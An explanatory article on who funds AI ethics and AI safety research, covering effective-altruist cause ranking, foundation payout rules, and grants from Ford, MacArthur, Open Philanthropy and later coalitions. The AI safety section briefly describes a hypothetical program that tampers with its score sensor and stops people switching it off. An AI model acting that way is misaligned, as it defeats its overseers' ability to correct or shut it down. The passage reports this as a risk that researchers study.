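# Who pays for AI ethics and AI safety research, and the disputes over their money

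## Two research communities and how foundations pay for research

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. Private donors have paid for much of the work in both, but the donors are mostly different. Long-established US foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have been among the main backers of AI ethics. AI safety grew with money from a few people with technology fortunes, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Members and outside critics of both communities disagree about which field has had more money, whether gifts to one came at the other's expense, and how much reliance on a few donors has affected what researchers study.

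### The two fields

AI ethics covers research and advocacy on harms from AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions that nobody is accountable for. It includes work that foundations label "AI accountability". Researchers ask, for example, whether a facial-recognition system makes more mistakes with the faces of some groups than others, or what recourse people have when an automated system turns down their loan application. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini studied racial and gender bias in facial recognition. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023), their research persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020. People in this field often look for the cause of a harm in the institution that uses the system and the history behind its data, as much as in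 the software.

AI safety covers research and advocacy on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control from advanced AI, up to human extinction. One typical question is how to stop a system from gaming the measure it is trained on. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for the funder Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky gave the example of a program that learns to play video games by maximising a score. A far more capable program, no longer confined to the game, could get the highest possible score by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from switching the program off. Safety researchers also ask whether the reasoning a language model writes out before answering reflects how it reached the answer, since people who monitor models would like to rely on that reasoning. Much of the work is technical, and much of it anticipates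 harms from systems more capable than those now in use.

Many researchers fit neither label. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by whether they used the vocabulary of safety, of ethics or of both. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used both vocabularies, 27 percent only that of safety and 22 percent only that of ethics. This is a generous way to count, because a single term from the other field is enough to make an author "mixed". Fewer than one paper in ten used both vocabularies, so the literature looks more divided than the people who write it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other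 field. Yet papers in both fields worked on several of the same problems, including how to explain a model's output, how to build sound tests and how to govern the technology.

Some researchers no longer use the labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" to divide the field. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and grouped them as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative, to include disciplines that might fall outside both camps. Another term, "alignment", refers to work on making AI systems act on human intentions or values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes it as sometimes a third camp and sometimes a part of either. A grant for research on explaining a model's decisions could count as either ethics or safety, so funding totals depend on who sorts the grants.

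### Effective altruism and its three tests

Many of the donors who chose AI safety came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to give where money does the most good. Scholars at Oxford first formalised the idea. Its followers have paid for malaria nets and campaigns against factory farming as well as AI research, and they share a way of choosing between causes. Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until 2025, applies three tests: how large and severe a problem is (importance), whether it already gets enough attention and money (neglect), and how likely extra resources are to make progress on it (tractability).

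The tests fit together as a piece of arithmetic. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, the aim is to estimate the good that one more dollar does. That quantity is hard to guess directly, so the guide splits it into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

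The factors correspond to scale, tractability and neglect, in that order. Suppose two problems are equally large and tractable, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion. An extra $1 million raises the smaller budget by 10 percent and the larger one by 0.1 percent, so it does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. This assumes that returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for later funding.

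AI safety ranks higher on scale, at least for donors who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If future generations count, a small cut in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal. In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, a 0.01 percent reduction in extinction risk is equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. The organisation calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgements.

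Karnofsky applied the tests to AI in his post. On scale, he defined "transformative" AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He thought the effects would probably be good but could be catastrophic. On neglect, he counted only a few organisations that worked on the risks, and after Elon Musk had turned to OpenAI he knew of no other private funder of similar size. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because researchers had pointed him to technical problems they could start on at once.

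By the same reasoning, he ranked other harms lower. He wrote that job losses and inequality from automation would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract somewhat more attention from others. He also listed surveillance as a concern, but thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI. So by these tests, a donor could take present-day harms seriously and still give the money to AI safety.

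80,000 Hours lists several of the method's weak points. An analyst can make a problem look more or less pressing by drawing its boundary differently. "Combating malaria", for example, scores better than "global health". AI ethics would look crowded if the analyst counted all civil-rights work as part of it, but badly neglected if only audits of algorithms counted. Neglect also counts in a problem's favor only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons. People disagree more deeply about whether to make the comparison at all. Someone who thinks society owes redress to people whom an algorithm has already wronged may not accept that a small probability of a vast future loss can take priority over them.

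### Kinds of funder

An endowed foundation pays for its work from the investment returns on a fortune that someone gave it, often long ago. At Ford and MacArthur, for example, the founders are dead, trustees govern, and staff choose grants within programmes.

US law requires private foundations to distribute money every year. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the starting point is 5 percent of a foundation's assets, after subtracting debts incurred to buy them and excluding property the foundation uses for its charitable work. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* says the assets are valued at their 12-month average, and that a foundation has a further year to make up a shortfall. A foundation with $10 billion in such assets therefore has to distribute about $500 million, before some adjustments. If it distributes $600 million, it can count the extra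 $100 million towards its requirement for up to five years afterwards. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30 percent of the missing amount, and another of 100 percent if it still has not distributed the money within 90 days of a notice. The foundation chooses which charitable causes to fund. An endowed foundation that wants to begin funding AI research has to take the money from its other programmes or pay out a larger share of its endowment.

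The same rule applies to a living donor's foundation, but the donor can still change its direction, add money to it or empty it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, is the most important example in AI safety. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna.

Good Ventures has no staff. It relies on Coefficient Giving, an advisory body whose employees study causes, investigate possible recipients and recommend grants. A separate legal entity then awards the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that this entity may be Good Ventures, a public charity or a social welfare organisation. It may also be a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor proposes gifts. So "Coefficient gave $5 million" means that Coefficient recommended $5 million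 in grants and another entity paid. Coefficient has close ties to its largest donors, since Tuna chairs its two main boards and Moskovitz sits on both. Its other clients supplied more than $200 million of the grants it directed in 2025.

A pooled fund collects money from several donors and lets one team choose the grants. EA Funds, which runs such funds within effective altruism, set up a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 with a full-time team, as *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes. Regranting is the broader practice of giving money to an intermediary that passes it on. The Ford Foundation, for instance, runs a fund against disability bias in algorithms through Borealis Philanthropy. Regranting lets a large foundation fund small groups without investigating each one, but it also makes double counting easy. If a foundation reports a $5 million grant to an intermediary,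 and the intermediary reports granting the same $5 million to ten research groups, a list with both entries shows $10 million even though the groups received only $5 million.

### What a grant figure measures

Newspapers report several different quantities as "funding". For example, a foundation might announce in January that it will put $50 million into AI research over five years. This is a pledge, or commitment, and the foundation may not yet know who will receive the money. In June its advisers recommend a three-year grant of $6 million to a university. In September the foundation pays the first $2 million, and by December the university has spent $500,000 of it on salaries. A reporter could give the year's funding as $50 million, $6 million, $2 million or $500,000.

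Coefficient Giving made a real commitment of this kind when it promised to reserve $175 million in 2026 for whatever GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would recommend. The IRS's *Qualifying distributions* specifies cash accounting, which counts money when it is paid, so in the invented case only the $2 million would normally count towards that year's payout. The exception is money that a foundation formally sets aside, for up to 60 months, for a major project.

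Grants also differ in how much freedom they give recipients, who must spend a project grant on agreed work but can spend general support as they see fit. Karnofsky argued for backing groups "based largely on their leadership and mission", without demanding immediate plans for impact, because new fields take years to grow. General support gives a funder less say over the next study, but the funder still has influence because the recipient will probably want a renewal.

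An investor receives a share in a company and may profit, whereas a donor gets no money back. The same person can be both. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, met the founders of the AI company DeepMind through the institute's founder and became the company's first investor. Only the donations belong in a total of philanthropic support for safety research. The distinction is not always clear, because US law lets foundations count "program-related investments", which they make mainly for a charitable purpose, towards their payout. Coefficient makes investments as well as grants, and was an early investor in Impossible Foods, which sells vegan burgers.

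### Crowding out

Crowding out occurs when money or attention for one cause reduces what another receives. Whether it has occurred depends on what the donor would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe.

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to an AI safety institute. If the donor would otherwise have given the money to a group that audits algorithms for bias, AI ethics has lost $10 million. If the money would have gone to malaria nets, AI ethics has lost nothing, but the nets would have saved about 1,800 children's lives, based on the estimate of about $5,500 per life in *Effective altruism in depth*. If the donor would have made no grant, no other cause has lost anything that year, though there may be less to give later. This last case is realistic, since Open Philanthropy's staff, when advising Good Ventures on how much to give, compared making a grant now with saving the money to give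 later. A foundation that distributes only the legal minimum has less room to wait, because it must soon give the money to some charity.

Observers have to infer what the donor would otherwise have done with the money from the donor's other gifts and stated reasons, and they can usually only estimate probabilities. If there was a 20 percent chance that the $10 million would have gone to AI ethics, the expected loss to AI ethics is $2 million.

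Crowding out can also happen without any donor switching causes. The new institute might hire a researcher who would otherwise have worked on discrimination, or take up the time a legislator's staff had for AI. Roytburg and Miller call the broad charge that concern with existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention from harms people already suffer the "distraction argument". Publicity about extreme risks could also increase funding for ethics, if it led a foundation that had never paid for AI research to start and the foundation chose to fund ethics.

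## The foundations that built AI accountability research, 2014–2020

Most of the foundations that paid for early AI ethics work came to it from older causes such as civil rights, journalism and access to the internet. In 2013 the Ford Foundation gave $338,000 to Upturn, a small Washington group with expertise in computing, law and public policy. Upturn was to help the Civil Rights Roundtable, a forum for civil rights groups, take part in debates about privacy and data. It was also to study how "big data" affected access to finance, and to advise on online voter registration. Lenders' use of personal data to decide who gets a loan later became a standard subject of AI ethics, though nobody called this work AI research at the time.

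Other funders' AI programmes also typically grew out of existing ones on human rights, journalistic freedom and democracy, according to interviews with four US funders for the European AI Fund's *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?* (2021). The big push into AI came around 2017. Several foundations kept "AI" out of their programme titles so that staff could also fund other technology work. MacArthur, for example, called its programme "Technology in the Public Interest".

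### From the open internet to algorithms

On 11 February 2015 five foundations launched the NetGain Partnership to coordinate their work on digital issues. They were Ford, MacArthur, Knight, George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Knight has its roots in a newspaper business and funds a lot of journalism. Together the five already spent about $50 million a year on internet and technology issues, according to the Ford Foundation's *Leading foundations join together to launch initiative*.

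The partners' most urgent concern at the time was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. A week before the launch, the head of the US communications regulator confirmed that he would propose regulating internet access much like telephone service. The Ford Foundation welcomed the timing in *At NetGain, working together for an open Internet*. In *Philanthropy Must Jump-Start a Digital Revolution for the Common Good* (2015), an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the partners described an internet with better access for the rich as a digital version of "separate but equal", the doctrine once used to justify racial segregation in American schools. Ford and Mozilla also ran a fellowship for technologists, and in *Open Web Fellows* Mozilla described many threats to the internet as "veiled threats to civil rights".

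NetGain's founding principles covered access, the public sphere, education, leadership, privacy and the foundations' own handling of data, but none mentioned AI. Foundations funded work on algorithms as part of related topics, such as who decides what people read online. In 2015, for instance, MacArthur paid $25,000 for two papers on who controls the public sphere "in the age of algorithms".

NetGain's first joint theme was "public interest technology", which meant getting more people with technical skills to work for civil society and government. In 2016 the partners announced $18 million for it. According to Open Society Foundations' *Five Major Foundations Announce Groundbreaking Plans to Develop Public Interest Technologists*, the five had agreed on $1.25 million in joint grants and had already given the other $17 million or so separately while exploring the field. One of the joint grants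 went to a Harvard programme that ran experiments with civil society groups and public bodies on how technologies affect civil liberties and consumer protection.

### The case for starting with present harms

The NetGain Partnership's 2018 framing paper, *Automation and the Quantified Society*, is the partners' fullest statement of why they should fund work on automated decisions. It starts from the fact that powerful institutions were already using software to make decisions about people's lives, and that many of those people had little power to object. The paper treats AI as one technique among several and also covers less advanced software, including older programs that institutions had begun to use in new ways.

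Machine learning finds patterns in historical data and uses them to make predictions. If police have searched one neighbourhood more heavily than another, their records will contain more arrests there, and a program trained on those records will predict more crime there. Police who follow the prediction will search the neighbourhood more and add more arrests to the data. The paper argues more generally that such systems can carry an unjust pattern into the future, which puts them at odds with civil rights groups, which aim to change that pattern.

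Minorities face a further problem: they are often what engineers call "edge cases", people whom a system does not handle well. Suppose a program screens benefit claims, 95 percent of them from a majority group and 5 percent from a minority. It misjudges 2 percent of the majority's claims and 20 percent of the minority's. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 percent, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 97 percent accuracy even though the program misjudges one in five minority claims. Detecting this disparity requires measuring each group's error rate separately.

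According to the paper, people also tend to trust computers too much, and handing decisions to software may change an institution's goals. Governments often lack the expertise to check what they are buying and turn to technology companies for help. A famous example of the harm that worried funders came in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica found that a program used in criminal courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants.

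Funders drew different but compatible lessons from this. Ford's president, Darren Walker, stressed inequality: "Philanthropy has a responsibility to ensure that technology makes the world more equal." Chris Stone of Open Society and Mark Surman of Mozilla talked about training technologists with public-spirited values. Alberto Ibargüen of Knight argued that "even algorithms have parents", and that foundations should try to influence the values those parents pass on. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, wanted developers to consider ethics and accountability from the earliest stages of design. MacArthur's staff thought that too many of the people in the debate were computer scientists and lawyers, and wanted to bring in social movements and people harmed by technology.

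The money was meant to go to research that exposed hidden systems, to groups that represented the people affected, and to legal and policy work that could force a change. Unlike the effective altruists' three tests, the foundations' reasoning starts from a mission that the funder already has. The NetGain Partnership describes its members as wanting to know whether digital technologies would "undermine or advance the issues they were developed to address". That is a good reason for a civil rights funder to take up algorithms, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on them or whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Nobody at the foundations seems to have published an estimate. They could reply that an estimate needs data on how often these systems fail and whom they hurt, and that they were proposing to fund the research that would provide it.

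### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The largest joint effort of these years began on 10 January 2017, when a group of donors announced a fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) gives the pledges:

| Donor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Omidyar Network, the investment and grant-making firm of Pierre and Pam Omidyar | $10 million |
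| Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn | $10 million |
| Knight Foundation | $5 million |
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | $1 million |
| Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment firm Raptor Group | $1 million |
| Total | $27 million |

Later accounts often give the total as $26 million. That figure appears in an evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) at the consultancy Caribou Digital, which lists the same donors and amounts, except for Pallotta, and credits the Omidyar share to Luminate, an offshoot of Omidyar Network. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's own page also named only four funders. The founders therefore pledged $27 million and the fund probably received $26 million, though the evaluators do not explain what happened to Pallotta's million. By either count, about three-quarters of the money came from two people with technology fortunes, one of whom, Hoffman,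 was on Microsoft's board at the time. Established foundations, though central to AI ethics, supplied less than a quarter of the field's best-known early fund.

The donors chose the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as "anchor institutions". The Media Lab builds experimental technology, and one of its projects, the Moral Machine, had already collected 2.5 million answers from the public about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The Berkman Klein Center studies the internet through law and policy. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* explains that a base in these two research centres could bring together voices that might be missing from industry-led efforts. The Miami Foundation, a charity that manages funds for other organisations, looked after the money.

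The first grants, in July 2017, totaled $7.6 million. According to Omidyar Network (2017), the two anchor institutions received $5.9 million for work on the news media, criminal justice and self-driving cars. Seven other groups shared $1.7 million. They included Access Now, a digital rights group that was preparing guidance on Europe's new data protection law, and ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute that planned a symposium on AI and inclusion.

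The organisers valued speed. Martin Tisné of Luminate later recalled "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all", and the Initiative's director, Tim Hwang, made grants without much formal process. Etulain and colleagues divide the $23.3 million that the Initiative awarded into three streams. The anchors received $14.5 million, groups that Hwang or the anchors already knew received $8.1 million, and only $750,000 went through an open competition, a 2019 call for projects on AI and the news.

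The weakness of this arrangement was that the two centres helped choose the grantees and also received 62 percent of the money. Under the founding plan, they sat with the donors on the board that distributed the awards, and Hwang later coordinated project selection with them. Five other Harvard units also won grants, bringing the university's total to about $9.6 million, or 41 percent of everything awarded. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States, and a small organisation outside these networks had little chance of a grant before 2019. However, a new field may have few experienced institutions to choose from, and an 18-member committee, with six voting members, advised on the choices from October 2017.

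The Initiative's spending also only partly matched the reasons its funders gave for it. Universities received 80 percent of the money, and advocacy organisations received 5 percent, as did think tanks and independent research groups. Media outlets received 4 percent. The Initiative therefore mainly funded work that produced evidence, though some of its smaller grants went to lawyers, campaigners and journalists. It also gave $250,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group with closer ties to AI safety than to civil rights, for work that included surveys of AI experts' forecasts.

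The Initiative wound down gradually. It funded the Media Lab for 2017 and 2018 and Berkman Klein for 2017 to 2019. Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director and one of the fund's principals, resigned in 2019 over the lab's gifts from Jeffrey Epstein. The European AI Fund says the Initiative ended in 2019, while Etulain and colleagues say 2022. Both dates can be right, because most grants date from 2017 to 2019 and the last project ended in 2022. In August 2021 the Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital to find out what the Initiative had achieved. The funders did not set up a second fund on the same model.

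The evaluators counted more than 250 publications and over a dozen software tools. In a random sample of 45 academic pieces, a third had at least 100 citations, while 31 percent had five or fewer. One grantee in four could link its work to a specific change in policy or practice. All the public-sector changes were local and in the United States, such as a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. Seven grantees, with $1.4 million between them, reported nothing beyond the papers or prototypes they had produced.

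These results are somewhat uncertain. The Initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to lead to change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its aims afterwards. Only eight of the 37 grantees they surveyed replied, and 25 of their 30 interviews were with grantees, who had reason to describe their own work favourably. Interviewees disagreed about whether the Initiative had built a community, and one respondent called the wider field "a morass". Harvard and MIT did not keep up their collaboration, and nobody made an official effort to bring the projects together.

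### Four organisations and their grants

Outside the Initiative, foundations supported a handful of new organisations directly. The Microsoft researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society in New York in 2013 to study the social effects of data and automation. Microsoft gave the founding money as a gift. Data & Society's *Funder List* names only Microsoft and its research arm for 2013. For 2014 it also names Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society, Sloan, Gates and Luminate, along with Samsung and the US National Science Foundation.

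The MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* lists the foundation's grants to the institute by year. In 2014 MacArthur made two large project grants: $875,000 for work on privacy and trust in support of its education programme, and $400,000 for a study of "intelligent systems", software that takes over decisions from human managers in fields such as medicine and finance. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported their total at the time as $1.2 million. MacArthur then switched to general support, giving $400,000 in 2016, $600,000 in 2018 and $900,000 in 2020. The first two of these grants each covered two years and the third covered three, so annual support rose from $200,000 to $300,000 and then stayed level.

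Other grants to Data & Society were smaller. The Ford Foundation gave $100,000 in 2014, and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative gave $200,000 for research on the human labour hidden inside AI systems. Data & Society also received public money through a National Science Foundation grant of $299,840, listed by the database Grantome, which ran from 2014 to 2016.

Ford's support for Upturn also shifted from funding projects to funding the organisation itself. After the 2013 grant, Ford gave another $480,000 in 2014 and $525,000 in 2016, still mainly to connect civil rights groups with technical experts. In October 2017 it gave $525,000 for both general support and strengthening the organisation. The following year Ford approved $2.3 million on similar terms, and later raised the grant to $3.05 million, to last until June 2022.

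Upturn's other funders joined when AI became prominent. The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Search* lists $750,000 in general support over three years from 2017, intended to help Upturn expand its work, particularly on AI. Luminate committed $750,000 over three years in 2018, and MacArthur made another three-year grant of $750,000 in 2020. Ford still accounted for more than two-thirds of the $7.2 million that the three funders committed.

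Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. The Ford Foundation gave the institute $250,000 that October for a staff member to guide research on AI and civil rights, and another $250,000 in 2019 as core support for its policy research. The Initiative gave it $662,000. The MacArthur Foundation gave it $40,000 in 2019 for two workshops where lawyers and other experts compared strategies for challenging algorithms in court.

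AI Now's largest recorded gift of the period was $1.5 million from Luminate in 2017. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* lists the gift twice with the same date and amount, almost certainly in error. The Initiative's $662,000 also overlaps with the Omidyar family's $10 million pledge, which paid for part of it.

Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI and facial recognition, had received at least $1.9 million by July 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy names Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla as the donors. It doesn't give the grants' dates or terms, so it is unclear how much of the money came before 2020.

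| Organisation | Foundation grants with known amounts | General support |
|---|---|---|
| Upturn | $7.2 million, 2013–2020 | at least $3.8 million |
| Data & Society | $3.6 million, 2014–2020 | at least $1.9 million |
| AI Now Institute | $2.7 million, 2017–2019 | $250,000, for one programme |
| Algorithmic Justice League | at least $1.9 million, by 2023 | not stated |

These are minimum figures, since several of Data & Society's funders are listed without amounts. The sums are small for foundations of this size. The European AI Fund reported that MacArthur's technology programme was the foundation's smallest, at a little over $5 million a year, and that annual budgets at the funders it surveyed ranged from $3 million to $14 million. The survey included Open Philanthropy, so that range covers more than AI ethics.

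### What the grants added to university and company work

Universities and companies were expanding their own work on ethics at the same time. Ben Green's introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) cites a list of more than 300 university courses on technology ethics and an analysis of 36 sets of AI principles, two from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Companies such as Google and Microsoft appointed ethics teams and advisory boards. Some growth would have happened without the foundations.

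Foundations helped speed up the teaching of ethics. Through the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies awarded $3.5 million between 2018 and 2020 to build ethics into undergraduate computer science. People who had made fortunes in technology were again prominent among the donors. Schmidt Futures belongs to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Newmark founded the classified-advertising site Craigslist.

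Grants made a clearer difference where universities and companies had little reason to pay. The Initiative gave $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), supporting a public records lawsuit, testimony and a campaign against government use of face surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used its $235,000 to file briefs arguing that defendants should be able to examine software used against them. Etulain and colleagues credit it with two precedent-setting court rulings. AI Now used part of its grant to develop "algorithmic impact assessments", a procedure for holding public agencies accountable for the automated systems they use. Technology companies that sell to those agencies would be unlikely to fund any of this work.

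The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology with data analysis, received $750,000 in start-up money and had raised $25 million by April 2019. The Initiative helped pay for the staff who raised the later money, but it can't take credit for all of it. In 2021 the European AI Fund noted that Europe had no comparable capacity for reporting on AI.

One of the smallest grants may have had the most influence on research. The Initiative gave $166,714 to an annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The workshop had been a small event attached to larger conferences, but it became an independent conference, now called FAccT. One of its organisers said that it "helped to establish" the subject in technical fields that had not taken it very seriously. That is an organiser's view of their own event, but the conference did grow quickly after its first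 meeting in 2018 and gave computer scientists and social scientists a place to publish together.

Companies funded this research from the start, and independent work was not sharply separated from industry-backed work. Microsoft continued to fund Data & Society until 2017. In May of that year the institute joined the Partnership on AI. Data & Society (2017) listed Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as the partnership's founding members. The ACLU was already a member. MacArthur gave the partnership core grants as part of its effort to bring companies, researchers and civil society together. AI Now's 2017 symposium had viewing parties in Google's offices.

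Some grantees later moved away from industry. Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) dates the institute's gift policy to January 2020. The institute refuses anonymous donations and turns down donors who might appear to influence its work. Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 and wrote that it had found no change in the attitude of member companies. NetGain had warned in its 2018 framing paper that gifts from the big platforms and their founders could draw attention to the best uses of AI and away from its structural risks. Critics soon went further, arguing that corporate money had captured much of the research on AI ethics.

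By 2021, most of the foundations that the European AI Fund interviewed had reduced their emphasis on research and were putting more into organisations that could use the findings. MacArthur backed new groups, many of them led by women of colour. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, several foundations gave founding grants to organisations such as Black in AI and Data for Black Lives.

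## Foundation money for AI ethics since 2021

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Exactly a year later she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which had already raised $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021). Bloomberg's *Timnit Gebru’s New Research Group Wants to Free AI* lists the funders as the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, and reports that DAIR planned to hire five researchers within a year.

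Most of the money seems to have come from the four funders other than Rockefeller. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* announced nearly $200,000 for the institute in March 2022, about 5 percent of the $3.7 million if it was part of that sum. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* omits Rockefeller.

Until then, foundations had often treated technology companies as partners, as MacArthur did when it supported the Partnership on AI. Gebru's departure gave them a concrete reason to pay for research outside those companies. A company can hold back a critical paper or part with its author to protect a technology it sells, a motive that foundations don't have. DAIR promised to be "independent from the structures and systems that incentivize profit over ethics". Its first research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, worked from South Africa on satellite image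 research that had no obvious commercial customer.

Gebru doubted that foundation money was enough to make DAIR independent. In an op-ed quoted by Tech Brew, Gebru wrote that the technology leaders who push out critics also "control big philanthropy", and that antagonising a potential funder would put colleagues' jobs at risk as well. Some of the foundations' money did come from technology. Mitch Kapor, for example, made a fortune with the software company Lotus. DAIR therefore planned to earn more of its income from consulting on AI ethics, which would make it less reliant on a few donors, though clients can also take offence at criticism.

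### The 2023 pledge

On 1 November 2023, while in Britain for an AI safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would coordinate their giving on AI. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists them as the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, Ford, the Heising-Simons Foundation, MacArthur, the Kapor Foundation, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Open Society and the Wallace Global Fund. They had "collectively committed more than $200 million" to work on democracy and rights, public-interest innovation, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules.

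Most of the foundations' own accounts describe the coalition's $200 million as money already in use, not a promise of future grants. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says the ten members "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", and the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023) says they were "already investing" more than that. Only the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) describes the coalition as formed "to invest $200 million". Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported that the members had invested $200 million so far and had not said how much they would add. The figure is therefore best read as mainly a total of existing funding, over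 an unstated number of years.

The members also counted a wide range of work, so a narrower definition would produce a smaller total. The MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, the joint press release, mentions projects against racial bias in AI, which are clearly AI ethics. It also mentions defending elections against disinformation, reforming computer science education, and new economic thinking on competition and trade.

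Very little of the $200 million can be traced. The joint release does not break the total down by foundation or list any grants. The only sum on record for a single member is a $30 million AI fund that Omidyar Network launched after the announcement. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported the fund, citing Axios, and described Omidyar Network as the first of the group to launch one. It is unclear whether the members counted this fund toward the total, of which it would be 15 percent. Anyone checking the rest would have to go through ten foundations' grant records and guess which grants were included.

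The pledge may have mattered more for how the foundations gave. They agreed to coordinate and to meet others in the field the following year to review progress. A Ford spokesperson told Beasley that Ford mostly gave its AI grantees general support over several years and hoped to persuade other funders to do the same.

### Humanity AI

A larger coalition, Humanity AI, followed on 14 October 2025, with ten foundations promising $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Ford, Kapor, Mozilla and Packard had also joined the 2023 pledge. The four newcomers were the Doris Duke Foundation, the education funder Lumina Foundation, the humanities funder Mellon Foundation, and the Siegel Family Endowment. Open Society, Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons and the Wallace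 Global Fund were not founding members, though they may still fund AI work separately.

The coalition again said it was acting because of the power of technology companies. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". In AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence*, Omidyar Network's president, Michele Jawando, cited both the companies' influence and the Trump administration's cuts to regulation, and argued that civil society needed more money to be heard.

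Each member has to make grants in at least one of five areas, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as follows:

- Democracy: protecting rights and freedoms as AI spreads.
- Education: making AI in schools and colleges serve students' interests.
- Humanities and culture: protecting artists' and creators' work from theft and strengthening their ownership of it.
- Labour and economy: using AI to improve people's work, and not to replace them.
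- Security: holding builders and users of AI to high standards, in anything from driverless cars to automated lending decisions.

Several of these headings cover research on biased or unaccountable systems, but they also cover much other work. A project that helps actors control digital copies of themselves would qualify, for example. The "security" heading is also broader than AI safety. Humanity AI will therefore probably spend well below the full $500 million on AI ethics.

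In autumn 2025, members began making what they call "aligned" grants from their own budgets, with input from the other members. They also pay into a pooled fund at Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors. The fund made its first grants in 2026. The launch announcements don't give the size of the pooled fund or each member's share of the $500 million. As with regranting, money that passes through the pool could be counted twice.

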